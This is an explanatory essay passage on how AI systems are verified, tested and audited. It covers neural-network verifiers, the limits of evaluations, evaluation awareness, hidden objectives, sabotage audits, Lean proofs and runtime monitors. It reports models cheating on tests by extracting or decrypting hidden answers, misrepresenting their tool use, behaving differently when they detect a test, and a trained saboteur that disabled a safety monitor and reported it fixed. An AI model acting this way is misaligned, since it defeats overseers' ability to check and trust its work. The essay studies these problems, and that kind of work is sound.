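Few organisations will spend 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of code correct. AI could change this, because a language model can attempt a proof many times and the proof checker will reject every wrong attempt.

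*A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), presents 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in much of the proof; 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust; and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the steps. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates are not strictly comparable. On an older test, which asks models to add missing hints to Dafny programs so that the solver can finish the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

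These programs are mostly short, and proving thousands of short functions is easier than proving one kernel, whose parts affect each other. But these results are for 2025 models, and the rise in the Dafny score suggests that any success rate will soon be out of date.

Writing the specification is a separate task. In *VERINA* (2025), Zhe Ye and colleagues asked models to write the program, the specification and the proof. The best model produced a correct specification for about half the tasks, but fewer than one in twenty of its first attempts at a proof succeeded. Bad specifications are a greater worry than failed proofs, because nothing catches them the way the checker catches a failed proof. Suppose a model specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is easy. The specification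 must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

### Proving things about a neural network

The methods used to verify seL4 depend on programmers having written code whose structure people can reason about. A neural network is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. But it does simple arithmetic with them, and people can prove things about arithmetic.

Many networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network could correct an aircraft's height using two ReLUs. Its input *x* is the distance above or below the assigned height, scaled from −1 to 1. One ReLU computes *a* = max(0, *x*), the other computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the strength of the correction is *y* = *a* + *b*. The specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

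The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This result neither proves the specification nor reveals a fault. The range is too wide because the method ignores the connection between *a* and *b*, which could both be 1 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once.

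Splitting the problem in two fixes this. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is zero or less, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. This proves the specification for every *x* in the range.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the reason earlier solvers could handle only very small networks.

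In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to avoid splitting most ReLUs into cases. Their method first lets a ReLU's output disagree with its input, so that a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities can find a candidate solution. It then repairs the disagreements one by one. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method may still have to split some ReLUs into cases, but often doesn't need to.

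They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. These networks were about ten times larger than any earlier methods could analyse. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

### The 2026 competition

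Researchers compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool has to prove that a network has a stated property or find a counterexample, usually within a few minutes. The 2025 results include seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results include 13 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, which won in both years.

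| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 139 | 38 | 23 |
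| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, and three of them settled all 186. The 47 refutations are also useful, because each gives engineers an input for which the network breaks a rule. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the competition's main track.

That percentage does not describe neural networks in general. Entrants vote on which sets of problems count towards the main score, and the researchers who propose a set often filter its problems for difficulty. One new set uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, yet the winner settled only 38 of the set's 60 problems.

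Such training also makes networks less accurate. One of these networks is meant to tolerate a change of up to 8 steps, on a scale of 255, in every colour value of an image. It labels 57% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove for only 35% of test images that the label is right and stays right under all such changes. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same images correctly, but without any such proof.

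A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table had all its properties proved, while nobody proved any for the much smaller traffic-sign recognisers, mostly because the properties were false. How much of the input may vary also matters. A proof in which only one pixel may vary covers far fewer images than one in which all 150,528 colour values that VGG-16 receives may vary.

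### How far this is from language models

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their parameter counts. The competition also includes two image classifiers that use the transformer design, as language models do. The larger has 76,000 parameters, so Kimi K2 is about 13 million times its size. The researchers who proposed these classifiers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers involve more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs.

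Faster tools would remove only part of the difficulty. The competition's sentence classifiers make decisions where a mistake could matter, such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. Researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The tools then tried to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

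A proof of this kind does not cover a rewording that falls outside the box, and it relies on the larger language model's work without checking it. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may describe inputs that could never occur. For images, a small change can be defined precisely as one in which no pixel changes by more than a certain amount, but nobody has an equally precise description of all the ways to ask the same question.

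### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs about networks treat their numbers as real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100 million. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that add up the same network's numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs, and a proof about real numbers may be false of both. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that this happens in practice, by finding inputs that broke a verifier's guarantees.

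The competition's organisers have struggled with this too. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on which version is used.

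Engineers can usually deal with rounding by leaving a margin. The proof that *y* is at most 1 supports a limit of 1.5, since rounding in so small a network would add far less than 0.5. Some tools also account for rounding in their calculations, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Mistakes in the verifiers are more worrying. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, which its author blamed partly on a late bug. Even the winning tool gave one, on a set of problems in which researchers had hidden counterexamples to catch faulty tools.

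The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote it over two months, and it finished less than 3% behind the winner. That is impressive evidence that AI can write verification tools, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, so people trust it because of its record. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check.

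### Whether AI systems can only be refuted

These results bear on a claim by Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for work on automatic verification. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) argues that testing is the only way to validate neural networks, because they can't be explained. Since testing can reveal defects but can't prove their absence, Sifakis concludes that an AI system's behavioural properties "can only be refuted". He thinks verification can prove such properties for traditional systems but not for AI.

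It is possible to prove properties of a system without explaining why the system works. Five tools have each proved 139 properties of the ACAS Xu networks using only the networks' parameters and a precise statement of each property. Testing can also support a claim as well as refute it. For example, 2,995 successes in a row are good evidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials like those in the test.

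The claim does hold for the systems that concern Sifakis most. Nobody can currently prove that a leading language model never gives dangerous advice, or that a driverless car never hits anyone on a public road. His distinction between "technical" systems, such as an autopilot, and systems whose outputs somebody has to interpret, such as a language model, helps explain why. In a technical system, a mathematical rule defines the correct output for each input. A proof needs such a rule, and a neural network can have one.

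He also reports that driving systems that can handle a difficult scene may fail in an easier one, so testers can't rely on only the hardest cases. This is a good reason to use proof wherever possible, because a proof covers the easy cases as well as the hard ones.

### "Never descend below 500 feet" and "hires well"

An engineer specifying that an aircraft never descends below 500 feet must first decide whether the limit means height above the ground or above sea level, and how the rule applies when the aircraft has to land. The rule is then a statement about one measurable number, and anyone with the flight's altitude record can tell whether the aircraft obeyed it.

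A simple proof can show that a controller will keep a descending aircraft from going below 500 feet. An aircraft that is descending at speed *v*, and can reduce that speed at a rate *r*, loses *v*²/(2*r*) of height before it levels off. At 50 feet per second, with a rate of 10 feet per second each second, it loses 125 feet. If the controls take a second to respond, it loses another 50 feet. The controller must therefore start to level the aircraft at 675 feet or higher. The proof assumes that the altimeter is right and that the aircraft responds as modeled, and engineers can test both assumptions.

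No such instrument exists for measuring whether a program "hires well". The employer could replace that goal with something measurable, such as "everyone it hires stays for at least two years". But two applicants may submit files that the program cannot tell apart, and one may stay while the other leaves. The program must treat them alike, just as the monitor had to treat identical logs alike, so only a program that hires nobody is certain to meet this specification.

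A looser specification, such as "at least 80% of the people it hires stay for two years", avoids that absurdity. But proving that the program meets it would require a model of how applicants behave, with numbers taken from records of past employees, and the proof could be no more reliable than those records. The employer might as well count how many of the people the program hires stay that long.

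Narrower claims about hiring are easier to prove. An employer might want to know that changing an applicant's surname never changes their score, or that more experience never lowers it. The competition already includes properties like the second, for networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and its new format can express comparisons between two runs of the same network. If the applicant ranker were a small network with numerical inputs, a verifier might prove both claims for every possible file, whereas changing surnames by hand tests only the files somebody tries. Current verifiers couldn't do this for a ranker that uses a large language model to process CVs.

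## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Because nobody can prove much about a large language model, the people who build and buy one mostly rely on tests. Suppose the employer replaces the applicant ranker with a language model and tries it on 500 old applications from people whose later performance it knows. The model does well, but it could still rank new applicants badly. Next year's applicants may write their CVs with AI, which could make their files very different from the old ones. The model may have scored well without judging anyone, for instance by using managers' comments left in the old files. Or it may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently from how it would with real applicants.

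Newer applications would help with the changed CVs, and deleting the comments would stop the model from using them. But a model that recognises one test may recognise the next one too.

### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict behaviour in use is to record a forecast before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which covers four releases of OpenAI's models and about 1.3 million conversations. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

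OpenAI's usual tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, those tests predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

The simulation's predictions of the rates were less impressive. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast might correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the rates would be the same as the previous model's, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

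The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. So technical details that a tester may overlook can affect how well a test predicts behaviour in use.

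Users change too. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

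Models that act through tools are harder to simulate. If an unreleased model could edit real files and send real messages during a test, it might do the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the tools' responses, using records of past responses and a copy of the relevant code. A third model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. This is encouraging, although a better judge might still notice the difference.

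### How to count cheating

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

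The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants to know how much honest work the model will do. It may understate what the model is able to do, which matters to anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding an answer takes different skills from solving the problem. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

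METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Better tests would help, but a capable model may find flaws that their designers missed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case involving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was answering questions from a public test of web research. After ordinary searching failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and decrypted the answers. Over 1,266 questions, it succeeded twice and failed in another 16 attempts. Such cases are rare, but they show that recognising a test can lead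 a model directly to cheat.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Models can easily recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. They seem to have recognised the tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

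A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about it unprompted. In tests of whether models deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real use, it did so in 0.018% of cases. The rates in the simulated conversations were much closer to those in real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure of awareness. This is a strong argument for building tests from real conversations.

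Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The simplest way to find out is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Almost all the models tested this way showed less bias. Such a note may have a stronger effect than the model's own suspicion, but the result shows that models can behave better when they think they are being checked.

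In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue aims of their own in secret. The models took fewer covert actions afterwards. According to Heidari and colleagues, the study also found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at noticing tests. After further training meant only to improve their abilities, models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so developers may increase this awareness without intending to.

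However, Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on the behaviour of openly available reasoning models. The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one model, Qwen3-32B, complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought it was being tested on its ability to follow instructions than when it thought its limits were being tested. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness, and has to measure its effect for each model and kind of test.

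It is difficult to tell whether a model suspects it is being tested if it doesn't say so. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models using a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity. At its best point in each model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. An AI judge found no sign that the model was aware of a test in at least 93.9% of the responses. The probe also predicted poorly which responses would mention a test, and in most of the models it did no better than a formula chosen at random.

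The judge's verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. Among responses from the trained versions of two of the models, 3% to 6% scored above zero on a cautious scale from 0 to 3, but 57% to 67% of the same responses did so on a scale from 0 to 100. It would be unwise to rely on any single figure for how often a model detects that it is being tested.

Researchers have tried to stop models from behaving differently in tests by altering the models' internal activity during a test. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of label in its code more often in tests than in real use. When they then suppressed its recognition of tests, it wrote code as it would in use. They could tell this had worked because they had created the difference themselves.

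With an ordinary model, the result is harder to interpret. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to "fake or suspicious content". The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Earlier tests may have made it look safer than it was, or suppressing the features may have also made it worse at noticing that a request is harmful. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations.

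### When a clean record proves nothing

METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain the logic behind this worry in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so nobody can use the record alone to tell them apart, as with the coding agent's identical logs.

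Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has a hidden aim. If a model with a hidden aim would pass every test just as a model without one would, then after 1,000 passes the chance is still 1 in 10. If it would give itself away in 1 test in 100, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is only about 1 in 23,000, and the evaluator can lower the chance of a hidden aim to about 1 in 200,000. Passing the tests is therefore useless as evidence only if the model would hide its aim perfectly. Tests can rule out careless deceivers, but the evaluator can't tell from a clean record how careful a deceiver would be. In theory, a model could even have hidden behaviours that no efficient test would find.

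Seth and Sankarapu don't think tests can establish that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, although recent laws increasingly call for evidence of this kind. They accept that tests can support many other claims, including claims about bias or about how well a model copes with specified changes to its input. One convincing success is also enough to show that a model has an ability.

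Bias tests may be less reliable than assumed. The models in *Value Leakage* showed less bias when told that they were being evaluated, so a bias test that a model recognises could also give a falsely good result. A test's reliability probably depends less on the type of claim being tested than on whether the model can recognise the test and would behave differently if it did.

### An audit that caught three saboteurs

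Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from behaviour alone. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that is a step in that direction. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent then questioned all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

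The auditor got all five models right, a result that coin tosses would produce one time in 32. In one incriminating transcript, the agent asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its overall scores and summary did not reflect this, partly because even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Human reading of the transcripts was therefore essential, and few organisations can afford much of it.

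The experiment shows that the audit can find a model that doesn't hide its sabotage, which any useful audit must be able to do. It doesn't answer Seth and Sankarapu, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues list hidden sabotage and evaluation awareness as problems for future work.

### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave identically in tests might still differ in their internal activity. Anthropic tested this idea in 2025 with a blind game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the automatic scoring system used to train it and concealed this. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to data. But we can't tell from this comparison how much the tools contributed, because access to data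 may also have helped the successful teams.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. It had learned habits, such as adding film recommendations and needless decimal places, that a fictional scoring system was said to reward. After training to hide this, it almost never revealed it, even when the automated questioner had been given the answer. Two indirect ways of questioning it also failed, though they had sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model.

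The model's internals were more revealing. One feature was active both when the model showed these habits and when it read documents describing them. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers already knew the secret objective when they noticed the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that had to discover the objective.

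*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison, gives less support to tools that examine a model's internals. It consists of 56 models with planted behaviours and an automated agent that investigates them. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that relied only on the models' answers to questions, especially when other models generated varied questions. Some tools that had performed well on their own did not help the agent. Its success also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the models, and those trained more thoroughly to conceal their behaviours were harder to audit.

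Researchers validating an auditing tool can score it only on hidden behaviours they already know about, so they plant the behaviours themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Human experts can't provide much evidence either, because a person who has learned the answer can't take the same test again, as *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes.

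Probes for deception have produced some of the best results. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Their usefulness depends on how common deception is. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. That might be good enough for choosing which responses people should read, but not for condemning a model.

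Such tools may also not measure what they are meant to. A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A popular method for separating these features has done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. A developer could also train a model to satisfy a probe without making the model more honest.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods can't yet establish that a model has no hidden objective. They propose trials in which a developer must support a narrow claim, such as that the model refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence. A probe must detect the relevant requests, disabling certain components must make the model refuse less often, and a comparison must show that the internal pattern appeared during safety training. An independent checker would then try to reproduce all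 three results. Requiring them to agree makes it less likely that one misleading result will deceive the checker.

The checker would need the model's weights, its internal activity and, for the comparison, an earlier version of the model. Seth and Sankarapu think secure computers could already run the simpler checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without revealing the weights to the checker. They think the full procedure is not yet feasible for models with more than about 400 billion. An employer who uses a closed model over the internet can examine only its output.

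## Whether checking each output can replace checking the system

For some tasks, checking the output is enough. Suppose somebody asks an untrusted program for the factors of 8,051. A person looking for them by trying the prime numbers in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83. But if the program answers 83 × 97, one multiplication shows that the answer is right, no matter who wrote the program, how it works or how often it has been wrong before.

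The advantage grows with the size of the number. A phone can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time on today's computers.

A check on an output must test everything the user asked for. A user who asks a program for the prime factors of 8,051 must confirm that both numbers are prime as well as multiply them, because the answer 1 × 8,051 also gives the right product.

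### Checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of checking individual outputs in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker decides whether to accept a program's answer for one particular input, and it may first run the program on other inputs. The checker must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the answer being checked is wrong.

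One of their checkers is for a program that determines whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. If the program's answer is "identical", the checker uses the program to find which point matches which, then compares the links. If the answer is "different", there is no matching to inspect, so the checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its names and runs the program to test whether the result is identical to the first network. If the networks really differ, a correct program always gets this right. If they are in fact identical, the shuffled copy could have come from either one, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the answer the checker expects. A wrong answer of "different" would survive 20 rounds about once in a million times.

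A certifying algorithm returns evidence, called a certificate, with every answer, which makes the answer easier to check. Ross McConnell and colleagues surveyed the idea in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan. Otherwise, it is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next, such as Ann with Bob, Bob with Carl and Carl with Ann. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, which is impossible with an odd number of guests, so the host can check a "no" as easily as a "yes".

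These methods check one answer at a time, so a program that has passed a thousand checks may still fail the next. Such a failure is acceptable if the user can manage without the answer, because a checker that rejects a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one.

### Code that arrives with a proof

A program can give the right answer and still do harm, for instance by factoring 8,051 correctly and then deleting the user's files. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that programs from strangers should arrive with a proof that they are safe to run. For a program that filters network traffic, it would work like this:

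1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as that the program may read only the message it is filtering.
2. The stranger sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out, from the program itself, what the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes it, and the computer runs the program.

If somebody alters the program in transit, the proof will usually no longer fit and the computer will reject the program. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too. The computer's owner doesn't have to trust the stranger who supplied the program or do the hard work of finding the proof. But the proof shows only that the program follows the policy, so a filter that lets through every malicious message could still pass.

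### What Lean certifies

AI-written mathematics now provides a large test of this approach. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the results have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic.

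The following month produced a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

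- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several separate proof checkers accept the proof.

Computers did most of this, but people had to judge whether the statement was correct. Lean can't check whether a formula means what its readers think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction stops at 0, so Lean will accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, though most readers would expect −1.

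Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but a less famous result may need definitions that nobody has vetted. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers into Lean. All the translations compiled, but experts found that 21 of the 494 items they examined did not match the original papers. That is only 4%, but one bad definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

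Checking the statements is at least much less work than checking the proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions Kallel and El Louadi's analysis of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the whole.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument published with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0, while the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean check passed even though the written proof was false.

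Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

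The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's method may rely on a step that Lean never checked.

### The results without Lean proofs

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean proofs, though this figure should be treated with caution. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) labels the main result as formalised in 19 of the 38 families it lists, but warns that the label does not mean anyone compiled the files or checked everything they depend on.

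The other results have the same status as any unreviewed paper. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These numbers are a poor guide to how many mistakes remain, because experts had hardly begun to read the papers.

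Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the mathematical results OpenAI published to prove correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect the validity of a result with a Lean proof, but a reader of an unchecked proof has to rely partly on the model's record, which is a poor guide if it leaves them out.

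Certificates also help only the people who can see them. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, an unsolved question about the mathematics behind particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had to trust the company and its committee.

### Runtime monitors and the Simplex architecture

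A mathematician can take months to check a proof, but the commands that steer a robot take effect at once. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a simple component that watches a complex one and takes over when the complex one reaches a limit. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a well-known design, the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them.

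Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot at up to 4 metres per second. The simple controller can only brake, which reduces the speed by 2 metres per second every second, so the robot needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle.
3. If the distance is more than 5.2 metres, the robot follows the network's proposal.
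4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

The limit is 5.2 metres because the robot may travel 0.4 metres before the monitor's next measurement and another 0.8 metres in the fifth of a second the brakes take to respond. Engineers can prove, without knowing anything about the network, that the robot will never hit a stationary obstacle, even if the network steers it towards one.

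The proof depends on the obstacles staying still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second would cover about 3.5 metres in the 2.3 seconds it might take to stop, so the limit would have to be about 8.7 metres. The monitor also relies on its sensors, so it can't protect a glass door they don't detect. A very cautious limit would stop the robot in any crowded aisle, though a rule based on its actual speed would let it creep forward.

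The design works only if a safe fallback exists and the monitor switches to it in time. The missile-warning computer has no such fallback. A warehouse robot can stop, but an airliner needs a simple backup controller that can fly it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the older 747's control laws. The main controller must keep the aircraft in conditions from which the backup can recover, so the monitor has to switch before the aircraft leaves them.

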